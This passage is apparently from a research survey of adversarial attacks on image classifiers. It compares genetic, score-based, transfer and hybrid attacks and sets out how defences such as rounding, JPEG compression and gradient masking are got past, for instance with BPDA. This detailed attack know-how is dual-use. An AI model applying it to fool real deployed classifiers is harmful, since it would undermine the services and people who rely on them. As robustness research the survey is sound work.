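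The same calculation suggests that keeping the best image wastes information. An attacker who combined all five measurements into one direction, as NES does, would gain about twice as much from a step of the same length. Crossover may recover some of this loss by combining good changes from different images.

For ImageNet images, random changes to 268,203 separate pixel values mostly cancel out, so Alzantot and colleagues evolve the noise at a lower resolution, 96 × 96 pixels in three colours, or 27,648 numbers. Before each query, they enlarge it to full size by bilinear resizing, in which each new value is a weighted average of the nearest values in the small version. A weighted average can't exceed the largest of the values being averaged, so the enlarged noise stays within the budget if the small version does. This method relies on the same regularity as the tiles in Bandits, but the noise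 changes gradually instead of jumping at the edge of each tile.

They also reduce mutation when the search stalls. Large mutations help at the start, but later they mostly damage an image that is already good. If the elite has not improved for 100 generations in a row, the attacker adds one to a counter k and sets

ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^k)

α = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9^k)

At first, each value has a 50% chance of mutating, by up to 40% of the budget. The mutation range reaches its minimum after the search has stalled ten times, and the mutation rate reaches its minimum after 16 stalls. Alzantot and colleagues found that this schedule needed fewer queries than any fixed mutation rate they tried.

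The released code also differs slightly here. It mutates every value during the first ten generations, and while the chosen class's probability is more than 0.4 below the top class's, it waits for 300 generations without progress instead of 100.

### Results on undefended models

Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack on 1,000 MNIST images, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, all of which the models classified correctly. For each image, they picked a random wrong class as the target. They compared the attack with ZOO, which estimates slopes pixel by pixel. They set the L-infinity budget to 0.30 on MNIST and 0.05 on the other two datasets, to match the average L-infinity size of ZOO's successful changes.

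| Model | Attack | Success rate | Median queries, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | ZOO | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| MNIST network | GenAttack | 100% | 996 |
| CIFAR-10 network | ZOO | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| CIFAR-10 network | GenAttack | 96.5% | 804 |
| Inception v3 | ZOO | 18% | 2,611,456 |
| Inception v3 | GenAttack without the two economies | 100% | 97,493 |
| Inception v3 | GenAttack | 100% | 11,081 |

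The median of 996 queries on MNIST amounts to about 166 generations of six images, or 199 if each elite image is queried only once, as in the released code. On Inception v3, low-resolution noise and adaptive mutation together cut the median by a factor of almost nine. The paper doesn't separate their effects. In the example that Alzantot and colleagues give with their code, getting Inception v3 to classify a squirrel as a parking meter took 74,171 queries without these two changes and 11,696 with them.

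The same instructions use a population of four on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with different mutation settings from the paper's, so following them won't exactly reproduce the published experiment.

GenAttack used over 2,000 times fewer queries than ZOO on the small images and 236 times fewer on Inception v3. Part of this gap arises because ZOO tries to keep the L2 length of the change small as well as fool the model, whereas GenAttack can use the whole L-infinity budget and stops at the first success. But ZOO also had a low success rate on Inception v3, which a few extra queries would not fix.

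The 100% success rate on Inception v3 should be read with some caution. If the true rate were 97%, a sample of 100 images would still contain no failures about 5% of the time. More importantly, Alzantot and colleagues allowed up to a million queries per image. At the commercial price mentioned earlier, the median attack would cost about $21, but one that used the full allowance about $2,400. The median is above 10,000 queries, so an attacker with the 10,000-query limit of the Bandits experiments would have succeeded on at most half of these images. The paper gives no mean or other measure of how long the slowest attacks took.

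### Comparison with NES and AutoZOOM

Two attacks that estimate gradients, and that appeared at about the same time, are much closer rivals than ZOO. One is the NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues. The other is AutoZOOM, which replaces ZOO's separate pixel slopes with estimates along random directions. Alzantot and colleagues list these figures for Inception v3:

| Attack | Median queries | L2 distance per pixel | L-infinity distance |
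|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | 11,081 | 0.00023 | 0.05 |
| AutoZOOM | 13,099 | 0.00081 | 0.75 |
| NES | 14,737 | 0.00019 | 0.05 |

AutoZOOM needed 18% more queries than GenAttack, even though its changes were 3.5 times as large in L2 and 15 times as large in L-infinity. An L-infinity distance of 0.75 means some pixel value changed by three quarters of the range from black to white. AutoZOOM can shrink its changes after the first success, but this takes many more queries, so Alzantot and colleagues recorded all three attacks at their first success.

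The advantage over NES is less convincing. Ilyas and colleagues reported a median of 11,550 queries for NES on this task, using 1,000 images. GenAttack's median is 25% below the NES figure in the table but only 4% below theirs. A difference that small could easily come from the choice of 100 images, so GenAttack and NES were probably about equally efficient.

### When crossover helps

Crossover is useful if the effects of changing different pixels roughly add up. A child can then inherit good changes to one part of the image from one parent and good changes to another part from the other parent. Crossover works badly if a change is useful only in combination with another.

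The toy classifier also shows this. The parents (0.03, −0.08, 0.08) and (0.03, 0.08, −0.08) have m = 0.234 and 0.554. In both, the last two pixels have opposite signs, which lowers m. A child that takes the second pixel from one parent and the third from the other has equal signs there, and m rises to 0.746 or 1.066. Every child that isn't a copy of a parent is worse than both parents, so crossover only adds noise here.

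Crossover also does nothing if both parents are the same image. Suppose the best of six images has twice the target probability of each of the others, and all six probabilities are still small. At a temperature of 0.3, the attacker picks the best image about two thirds of the time when choosing a parent, and 47% of children have the same image for both parents. Only mutation changes those children. A higher temperature would mix the population more, but it would also make the attacker choose weaker images as parents more often.

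Alzantot and colleagues varied the population size and the mutation rate but didn't test a version without crossover, so their results don't show how much crossover contributes. A good score-based attack evidently needs neither crossover nor a population. In *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020) keep a single image, change one random pixel at a time and keep the change if the score improves. They looked for images on which two models disagree and found them in 99.2% of cases, against 73.1% and 76.9% for adapted versions of two other black-box attacks, SimBA and TREMBA. *Square Attack* (2019) also describes a random search with one candidate, but it changes square patches instead of single pixels. On Inception v3, with between 100 and 1,000 queries, its success rate was over 10% higher than that of every other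 method compared, including SignHunter.

The most direct criticism of crossover comes from Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*. They argue that mixing two perturbations pixel by pixel destroys the patterns that made them work. Their replacement draws a curve between the two parents, bends it with five gradient steps so that the loss is high at three points along it, and takes the best points from each half as children. They compared this with a conventional genetic algorithm that uses a coin flip for each pixel, with a population of 30 in both cases:

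| Images and budget | Success, coin flips | Mean queries, coin flips | Success, curve | Mean queries, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.3% | 12,329 | 100% | 628 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 6.7% | 28,052 | 100% | 513 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.3% | 16,446 | 100% | 375 |
| ImageNet, L2, 2 | 13.3% | 26,103 | 100% | 375 |

These results are weaker evidence about crossover than they seem. The curve method needs white-box access, and a few ordinary gradient steps are enough to fool undefended networks. On ImageNet the attack finished after one generation on average, which leaves almost no time for evolution. The query counts also omit the backward passes. A fairer test of pixel-wise mixing would either give both methods the same gradient steps or remove those steps from both.

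The L2 rows show a weakness of random pixel changes. The L2 limit applies to all pixels together, so useless changes leave less room for helpful ones. Alzantot and colleagues tested GenAttack only under L-infinity limits, which suit it better.

### What the scores must reveal

GenAttack doesn't need a gradient, but it does need scores that distinguish a slightly better image from a slightly worse one. With 1,000 classes, a random target class often starts with a probability below 0.001. If the attacker sees probabilities rounded to two decimal places, every image in the population then shows a target probability of zero. The released code uses a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so all six images get a fitness of about −69. The attacker then chooses parents with equal probability and keeps an arbitrary image as the elite, so the search is random until an image happens to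 reach a probability of 0.005.

An overconfident model has the same effect, even without deliberate rounding. In the earlier example where a defender multiplies the toy classifier's output by 1,000, A and B have log-odds of 232 and 196 for the true class. Both probabilities of the wrong class are too small for the released code's single-precision arithmetic to represent, so the two images tie. Their successful child still fools the classifier, but the attacker has no guidance towards it. Tricks that make gradients vanish can therefore also hinder an attack that doesn't use gradients, which escapes them only if the probabilities still distinguish better candidates from worse ones.

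### Later evolutionary attacks

The fitness function in the later *POBA-GA* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2019) scores each image on the size of its perturbation as well as on how far it misleads the model. GenAttack stops at the first image that works within the budget, so it doesn't go on to search for a less visible one. *POBA-GA* also starts with several kinds of noise, varying the number and size of the altered points, to make the population more diverse. But the paper describes this starting population inconsistently, as random noise in one place and as including images made by seven other methods in another. Most of those methods need gradients, so an attacker would need a surrogate model to use them.

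Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2023), in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples*, changed the candidates to lists of altered pixels with their positions and new colours. The attacker can add, delete or change entries. It changes colours by differential evolution, which takes the value from one candidate and adds a scaled difference between two others. The size of these changes therefore depends on how spread out the population is.

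Bartlett and colleagues tested two versions, Pixel-SOO and Pixel-MOO, in untargeted attacks on five networks. Pixel-SOO reduces the gap between the two highest probabilities until the label changes. Pixel-MOO also tries to alter as few pixels as possible, and it produced subtler changes but needed more generations. Both always succeeded within the search limit, but BMI-FGSM, which approximates gradient signs with differential evolution and then adds momentum, had difficulty on all five. Bartlett and colleagues call the study preliminary. Their attack limits the number of altered pixels instead of the change to each one, so its success rates aren't comparable with GenAttack's.

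An evolutionary attack can also evolve the input to an image generator instead of the pixels. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic pictures from a list of random numbers. The attack evolves that list, which has 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects, and submits the resulting pictures to the classifier. The search space is far smaller than it would be with pixels, and the changes can affect an object's shape instead of adding noise to it.

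Nesmachnow and Toutouh's best success rates were 35% for digits and up to 75% for objects. These aren't directly comparable with GenAttack's higher rates. The digit figure is the share of 1.5 million generated pictures that counted as attacks, many from the same run, whereas GenAttack's is the share of given photographs that the attacker managed to alter. Their method also has no original image, and so no perturbation budget. A picture is adversarial only if a person would still recognise the intended class, and the fitness function can't check that. They describe attacks in pixel space as often limited to untargeted goals, which isn't true of GenAttack.

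Simple genetic attacks are also still in use. *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025) includes one in which a coin flip decides whether two children swap each pixel. Mutation then adds noise to a random 10% of an image's pixels, while the best image stays unchanged. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) links population methods to gradient estimation by relating the family of methods behind NES to one in which a group of candidates moves towards a weighted average of its best members.

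Kim and colleagues instead combine evolution with exact gradients. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, their attack succeeded on 40.5% of the images that the network had classified correctly, compared with 39.6% for PGD and 40.3% for AutoAttack. The population therefore added almost nothing when the gradient was already informative. The researchers then rounded the input to six brightness levels, which removes the gradient almost everywhere. Their attack succeeded on 53.8% of images and PGD on 13.5%. AutoAttack's reported success rate was 0.0%, but something probably went wrong in that run, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and should have fooled the network on at least some images.

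## How strong each attack is under comparable conditions

The best-known figures for the four attacks come from experiments that differ in almost every setting:

| Attack | Images and networks | L-infinity budget | Goal | Limit per image | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST and CIFAR-10; networks trained to resist PGD | 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Untargeted | 7 to 100 steps, up to 20 restarts | Steps, each with a forward and a backward pass |
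| MI-FGSM | 1,000 ImageNet images; four ordinary networks, each attacked through another | 16/255 | Untargeted | 10 steps on the surrogate | No queries during the search |
| Bandits | 10,000 ImageNet images; mainly Inception v3 | 0.05 | Untargeted | 10,000 queries | Mean over successful attacks |
| GenAttack | 1,000 MNIST, 1,000 CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet images; undefended networks | 0.30 on MNIST, 0.05 on the others | Targeted | A million queries on ImageNet | Median over successful attacks |

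The attacks can't be ranked by their reported success rates, because those rates were measured on networks with different defences. PGD fooled Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which had been trained to resist it, on about 48% of the images the network had classified correctly. Bandits fooled Inception v3, which had no defence, on 95.4%. The higher rate for Bandits is therefore not evidence that its estimated gradient is better than the exact gradient PGD uses.

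Even the undefended networks differ in accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network that Alzantot and colleagues attacked classified only 80% of ordinary test images correctly, while many later networks exceed 90%.

The query counts are just as hard to compare. GenAttack's median of 11,081 queries for targeted attacks is about ten times Bandits' mean of 1,117 for untargeted ones. Ilyas and colleagues ran NES on Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 0.05 in both of their papers, and it needed a median of 11,550 queries for targeted attacks and a mean of 1,735 for untargeted ones. Most of the tenfold gap could therefore come from the experimental conditions rather than the attacks.

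NES also allows a rough comparison of GenAttack and Bandits. GenAttack and NES were about equally efficient in targeted attacks, while Bandits used 59% fewer queries than NES on the images that NES attacked successfully. Bandits therefore looks about twice as efficient as GenAttack, rather than ten times. This assumes that its advantage over NES would be similar in targeted attacks, which nobody seems to have checked.

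### Studies with a shared protocol

No published study appears to have tested PGD, MI-FGSM, Bandits and GenAttack together under comparable conditions. Several have tested one or two of them alongside other attacks.

Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021), in *BreakingBED*, ran PGD and GenAttack on the same networks. They wanted to know whether compressing a network, for example by removing some of its weights, makes it easier to fool. Their results for an uncompressed ResNet-50 on ImageNet include:

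| Attack | Budget | Search | Accuracy on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 75.4% |
| FGSM | 2 | 1 step | 22.2% |
| PGD | 0.5 | 5 steps | 0.3% |
| GenAttack | 8 | 200 generations of six images | 21.3% |
| GenAttack | 12 | 200 generations of six images | 13.2% |

If all the budgets are on the same pixel scale, PGD did far more damage with a sixteenth of the smaller of GenAttack's budgets. PGD took five gradient steps, while GenAttack made at least 1,000 queries.

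The comparison is unfair to GenAttack in two other ways, though. GenAttack had to produce a chosen wrong class, which it did on 12.8% of images at the smaller budget, while PGD could succeed with any wrong class. And 1,000 queries is less than a tenth of the median that Alzantot and colleagues needed on ImageNet. So the table shows how much the gradient helps an attacker who can make few queries, but not how far behind GenAttack would be after a full search.

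On CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 2 reduced an ordinary ResNet-20 to the accuracy of random guessing within five steps, and the deeper ResNet-56 within ten. GenAttack did better than LocalSearch, which also uses no gradient. LocalSearch, with a budget of 16, didn't reduce any of the networks to random guessing in 200 iterations. GenAttack had a budget of only 8, but Vemparala and colleagues class every network except the binary ones as brittle against it.

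Binary networks restrict their weights and internal signals to two values. GenAttack made an ordinary ResNet-18 predict the chosen class on 14.5% of ImageNet images, but it succeeded on only 0.6% against a binary version. PGD with a budget of 0.5 still cut the binary network's accuracy from 49.1% to 0.8%. A longer search might not have helped GenAttack, since doubling it from 200 to 400 generations on another binary network raised the targeted success rate only from 1.5% to 1.6%. Vemparala and colleagues attribute this resistance to GenAttack to the coarse internal values. Many small changes to the image may leave such a network's output almost the same, which gives the attacker little basis for choosing parents for the next generation.

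Cinà and colleagues provide a much fairer test of attacks that use the exact gradient. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They measured accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets rather than at just one, and computed the area under the resulting curve, which is smaller for stronger attacks.

The score, called optimality, compares this area with the one left by an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest successful change that any tested attack found for each image:

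optimality = (A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

A₀ is the area if no attack succeeds, A is the area for the attack being scored, and A* is the area for the best attack. If A₀ is 100 and A* is 20, an attack that leaves an area of 28 scores (100 − 28)/(100 − 20) = 72/80, or 90%.

PGD needs a perturbation budget in advance, so Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten budgets, with about 100 steps at each, raising the budget after a failure and lowering it after a success. In L-infinity attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, one of them undefended, the weakest implementation of FGSM scored 62.9%, the best implementation of PGD 93.2% and I-FGSM 94.6%. The targeted version of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6%. Taking many small steps therefore raised the score far more than later refinements to the step rule and the loss did.

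The choice of software could matter more than the choice of attack. On ImageNet, one library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97.0% and the original code scored 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to the default loss. Another library's version did badly on CIFAR-10 because it restarted five times by default and used up its passes. A benchmark that compares PGD and Bandits implementations written by different people could easily be measuring differences in such defaults.

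Cinà and colleagues didn't include MI-FGSM, but Croce and Hein tested a version of PGD with momentum on networks whose weights they had. They tried seven fixed step sizes for 1,000 iterations each, and the runs all tended to level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. Momentum therefore doesn't remove the need to choose a good step size, even though it greatly helps attacks transfer.

*BlackboxBench* tests 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based black-box attacks in one code base on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, with 14,950 evaluations, or about 250 per attack. Sharing code removes many accidental differences between experiments, but transfer rates and query counts are still different kinds of measurement because the two types of attacker start with different resources.

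Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare attacks only under the same threat model, meaning the same data, surrogates and feedback from the target. An experimenter could give all four attacks access to the target's weights and count forward passes. This would measure how efficiently each attack searches, but not which is the greatest danger to a service that keeps its weights private.

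### Is a gradient estimate worth its queries?

Bandits and Square Attack need the same access to the target, so they can be compared directly. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce, Flammarion and Hein, is a random search. Under an L-infinity budget it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, setting each colour in each stripe to +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and give each colour in it a new random sign, again at the full budget.
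3. Query the target. Keep the new square if the margin between the true class and the best wrong class shrinks, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

The squares rely on the same regularity as the tiles in Bandits, but the attacker only learns whether each complete candidate is better than the previous one and never measures a gradient.

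On the toy classifier, a square can cover just one pixel. Suppose the attacker starts at (−0.10, −0.10, −0.10), where m is 1.5. They flip the third pixel to 0.10, which lowers m to 0.7, and keep the change. Flipping the first pixel then gives m = −0.3, so the attack succeeds on its third query.

The order of the flips was lucky. If the attacker had flipped the second pixel and then the first, m would have fallen to 1.1 and then to 0.1. Every further flip from there raises m, so the search would be stuck in the same corner where PGD got stuck after an unlucky start. Random search can also get stuck at local maxima of the loss, and a new start may be the only way out.

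The probes in Bandits stay close to the current image, so they are unlikely to change the label unless the image is already close to being misclassified. Every query in Square Attack is a candidate that uses the full perturbation budget, so any of them could end the attack. Suya and colleagues found that about 35% of untargeted attacks succeeded on the first query. Average query counts for untargeted attacks therefore depend heavily on how many images are this easy to attack.

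The *Square Attack* paper uses the same perturbation budgets and 10,000-query limit as Ilyas and colleagues. On Inception v3 under the L-infinity budget, Bandits failed on about 3% of images and averaged roughly 950 queries, while Square Attack failed on about 0.3% and averaged roughly 200. Bandits did slightly better in this rerun than in its own paper, so weak settings are unlikely to explain the gap. The median for Bandits was about 220 queries, less than a quarter of its mean, which is another reason not to compare one paper's median with another's mean.

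Square Attack's lead over Bandits was much smaller under the L2 budget. It failed on about 7% of images and averaged around 1,100 queries, while Bandits failed on about 10% and averaged around 1,500. Changing a large patch is less suitable under L2 because every changed pixel uses up part of a shared budget.

Suya and colleagues describe a similar pattern across many attacks in their survey. Methods that don't estimate a gradient tend to do better with a fixed perturbation budget, especially in L-infinity, while gradient-estimating methods tend to do better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Under the conditions in which Bandits became known, estimating the gradient doesn't seem to justify the queries it uses. This is evidence against estimating gradients from small probes, but not against using prior knowledge about images, since Square Attack relies on that too.

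It also isn't evidence in favour of GenAttack, whose published results have a different goal and query limit.

### Combining a surrogate with queries

An attacker who has a surrogate and can also query the target can combine a transfer attack such as MI-FGSM with a query attack such as Bandits. Suya and colleagues call such combinations hybrid attacks and divide them into two types. In one, the attacker uses the surrogate to find a starting image or promising directions for a query attack. In the other, the attacker uses the target's outputs to improve the surrogates, for example by retraining them or changing their weights in an ensemble.

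The toy classifier shows how a starting image can help. The earlier transfer attack failed at (0.10, −0.10, −0.10), where m is 0.5 on the target, although two of the three pixels were right. If a random search from that point flips the third pixel, m falls to −0.3. The attacker has fixed the surrogate's mistake with one query. (If the search flips the second pixel first, it keeps that change and ends up in the bad corner again.)

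Suya and colleagues tested this idea on ODS-RGF, a published hybrid attack. ODS-RGF estimates the target's gradient by finite differences, but takes its directions from surrogates instead of drawing them blindly. Its paper reported better results than Square Attack, which had no surrogates to help it. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first attacks the surrogates and then runs Square Attack only on images that fail to transfer:

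| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With equal resources, the ranking reversed, and the simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as the attack previously claimed to be better.

Most of the reduction in queries probably comes from images that need no search. If an image that transfers takes one query and the others take Square Attack's usual average, about 95% of the images must have transferred to bring the overall average down to 117. If only 20% had transferred, the average would be about 1,850. A hybrid attack's query count therefore depends largely on how closely the surrogates resemble the target.

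The set-up again made a large difference. Square Attack averaged 2,317 queries here, compared with about 200 on Inception v3 in its own paper.

### Equal steps or equal time?

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps. Suya and colleagues think this is the wrong limit, because an attacker cares about how much time or money they have, and a step takes much longer in some attacks than in others.

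One study ran 11 variants of I-FGSM, many with momentum, on 100 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Each variant attacked four surrogate networks together, none of which was a target. For targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, the study extended the runs from the usual 40 steps to 100, and then gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images.

MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with the random resizing of DIM, was slightly behind SMI-FGSM at equal steps but ahead at equal time. SMI-FGSM steadies the gradient by also using information from other regions of the image, but takes nearly twice as long per step. With enough time, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, then fluctuated between 70% and 80%. With only 100 images, a difference of a few points between attacks could easily be chance.

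These rates are far higher than the 11% to 18% that Dong and colleagues reached with MI-FGSM in targeted transfer, even with three times the budget. Longer runs and resizing can't account for the whole gain, because the networks and surrogates also differ, but a short run can clearly make a momentum attack look weaker than it is.

The attacker also has trouble knowing when to stop. The surrogates misclassified every image almost at once, but success on the target kept rising for many more steps, so an attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogates were fooled would have missed much of the transfer success. Longer runs don't always help, though. Dong and colleagues had found that extra steps made untargeted attacks with plain I-FGSM transfer worse.

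Local computing time matters for query attacks too, because it can change which one is stronger. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks. The one based on Bayesian optimisation, which models the results so far to choose the next query, did better with few queries. RayS, a simple search, did better when both attacks had the same amount of time.

Easy tests can hide differences between attacks. According to Suya and colleagues, almost all transfer attacks on ordinary networks approach 100% untargeted success if the perturbation budget is large enough. When they halved the budget to 8/255, success on Inception v3 could drop below 60%, and the ranking of the attacks could change.

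### Current standing on undefended models

PGD is still competitive when the attacker has the weights. Almost any iterated gradient attack succeeds against an undefended network, often within a few steps. Better attacks such as Auto-PGD can find smaller changes to the image, but they can barely raise the success rate on these networks.

MI-FGSM is now mainly a baseline, because later methods such as OPS transfer far better. Momentum is still useful in other attacks, as the results for MIDI-FGSM show.

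The best transfer attacks in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark also reduce the need for queries. With OPS, an attacker who has a suitable ResNet-50 could fool Inception v3 on almost 99% of images by submitting each altered image once. Bandits averaged over a thousand queries on that network, though with a slightly smaller perturbation budget of 0.05. Score-based attacks are still important for an attacker who has no good surrogate or needs the classifier to output a particular wrong class.

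Square Attack is now a better choice than Bandits for such an attacker under an L-infinity limit, because it needs about a fifth as many queries and fails less often. Bandits is more competitive under an L2 limit, but there too it is mostly a baseline for newer methods.

Researchers also still use GenAttack as a baseline to see what an attacker can do without estimating gradients, but Square Attack is now a more demanding test.

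The recent query counts are harder to use than the transfer rates. Kim and colleagues' 2026 average of 375 queries on ImageNet depends on exact gradient steps, so a score-based attacker couldn't reproduce it. Hybrid-Square, from 2023, still has the lowest average in the comparisons above, at 117 queries, but it requires four good surrogates.

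## Defences and restricted services that change the order

Most of the comparisons so far used undefended networks and services that return every score. A defence can change which attack is strongest, as well as how often each one succeeds. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran untargeted attacks on eight CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 8/255. Five of the networks kept these accuracies:

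| Attack | Undefended | PGD-trained | JPEG | RSE | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 87.3% | 80.9% | 86.1% | 94.1% |
| I-FGSM, white-box | 0.0% | 48.3% | 3.2% | 23.5% | 12.2% |
| MI-FGSM, transfer | 71.5% | 70.4% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 70.4% |
| NES, score-based | 0.0% | 65.5% | 2.1% | 79.7% | 12.1% |
| NATTACK, score-based | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 2.4% |

The JPEG network compresses each image before classifying it. RSE adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions, and ADP combines several networks trained to give diverse predictions. NATTACK adjusts a bell-shaped distribution of altered images around the original until random samples from it tend to fool the network. Both score-based attacks could make up to 20,000 queries.

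The benchmark doesn't include Bandits or GenAttack, and it leaves out PGD because I-FGSM usually gives similar results. NES is the attack in the table most similar to Bandits.

The white-box attack is the strongest, or tied for strongest, on the first two networks, but NATTACK beats it on the JPEG and ADP networks. On RSE, a transfer attack that makes no queries is stronger than NES. The transfer attack is weak on the undefended network partly because its surrogate was an adversarially trained network. Dong and colleagues chose that surrogate because images made on the less robust networks rarely fooled the PGD-trained network.

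### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask its gradients and leave PGD without a useful gradient to follow. The defence can include an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Or it can process the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

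A sign of gradient masking is that a transfer or score-based attack beats white-box PGD on the same model, with the same goal and budget. PGD has then missed some adversarial images, so the robust accuracy measured with it is too high. On ADP, for example, the white-box attack left 12.2% accuracy and NATTACK left 2.4%, so the white-box figure overstates the network's robustness by at least 9.8 points.

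Thermometer encoding, a clearer case, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. Images made to attack an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy further, to 67%, which Athalye and colleagues took as evidence of masking. When they replaced the jumps in the encoding with smooth ramps to compute the gradient, accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they report for Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses no encoding.

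Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, all tested against white-box attackers and none with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partially. The claims for the other two, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a variant of it, held up.

Athalye and colleagues also list four other warning signs:

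- A single gradient step beats an iterated attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

If an attack fails even with an unlimited perturbation budget, something must be wrong with the search, because the attacker could have replaced the image with one from another class.

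### Rounding and compression

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a smaller number of levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Both leave the picture looking much the same, but they stop ordinary backpropagation from giving a useful gradient. Rounding is a step function, which is flat almost everywhere, so PGD gets a gradient of zero and doesn't change the image.

A white-box attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real transformation when computing the loss but uses a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. For rounding and JPEG, the approximation can be the identity function, which returns the image unchanged, because the transformation's output is close to its input. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

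Suppose the toy classifier rounds every pixel change to the nearest 0.05. PGD with the true derivative stays at its starting point. BPDA ignores the rounding when computing the derivative, so it recovers the original slopes of −5, 2 and 0. Steps of 0.05 land on the rounded levels, so the attack follows the same path as on the undefended classifier and succeeds at the second step.

Athalye and colleagues used Inception v3 to test five transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues, who had reported over 60% accuracy for the strongest ones. Athalye's team used BPDA for the transformations without a useful derivative and averaging for the random ones. Their attacks reached 100% targeted success and reduced accuracy to zero.

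An attacker without the weights can't run BPDA on the target, but GenAttack can query the target with the transformation in place. Alzantot and colleagues obtained these results in targeted attacks, with query counts that are presumably medians:

| Images | Defence | L-infinity budget | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
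| CIFAR-10 | JPEG | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| ImageNet | None | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| ImageNet | Bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| ImageNet | JPEG | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

Bit-depth reduction slowed GenAttack but hardly lowered its success rate. GenAttack's results against JPEG compression are less impressive, because it could change each pixel value by about 38 steps out of 255, three times the usual limit. They don't show how it would do within the usual limit.

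On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% of images against bit-depth reduction and 0% against JPEG compression. Alzantot and colleagues argue that attacks that estimate gradients, including NES and AutoZOOM, can't be applied directly to such defences. Suya and colleagues call gradient estimation "illogical" for non-differentiable models.

An attacker can still estimate slopes by finite differences when a defence rounds the input, because the method needs only two outputs and the distance between the inputs, not a derivative. On the toy classifier with rounding, moving the first pixel by 0.01 gives a measured slope of zero, because the change rounds back to zero. Moving it by 0.05 lowers m from 0.8 to 0.55, which gives the correct slope of −5. The attacker only has to choose a change large enough that rounding does not remove it.

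The benchmark results show that gradient estimation can work against a transformation without a derivative. NES reduced the JPEG network's accuracy from 80.9% to 2.1%, with about a fifth of the budget GenAttack had against JPEG. The NES attack was untargeted and used small images, so the result doesn't prove that NES would match GenAttack on ImageNet.

ZOO's failure has other likely causes. It rarely succeeded even without a defence, and rounding can easily erase its changes to single pixel values. BanditAttack's default probes are also small enough for rounding to erase. According to *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019), compression or even simple rounding can remove the subtle changes that query attacks make. GenAttack's early mutations move a pixel value by up to 0.02 at a budget of 0.05, so many of them survive. The size of the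 probes seems to matter more here than whether the attacker estimates a gradient.

### Attackers who don't expect the defence

Preprocessing works much better against an attacker who hasn't allowed for it. *MissClick* (2026) describes attacks on models that find a button or other element in a screenshot. Untargeted attacks on one of these models, OS-Atlas, succeeded 75.1% of the time. JPEG compression or a slight blur, applied after the attack had finished, reduced this to below 21% and targeted success to below 5%. The JPEG quality setting was 75, as in the GenAttack experiments, where the attacker could search with the defence in place. *MissClick* warns that its results don't establish robustness to an attacker who optimises through the preprocessing.

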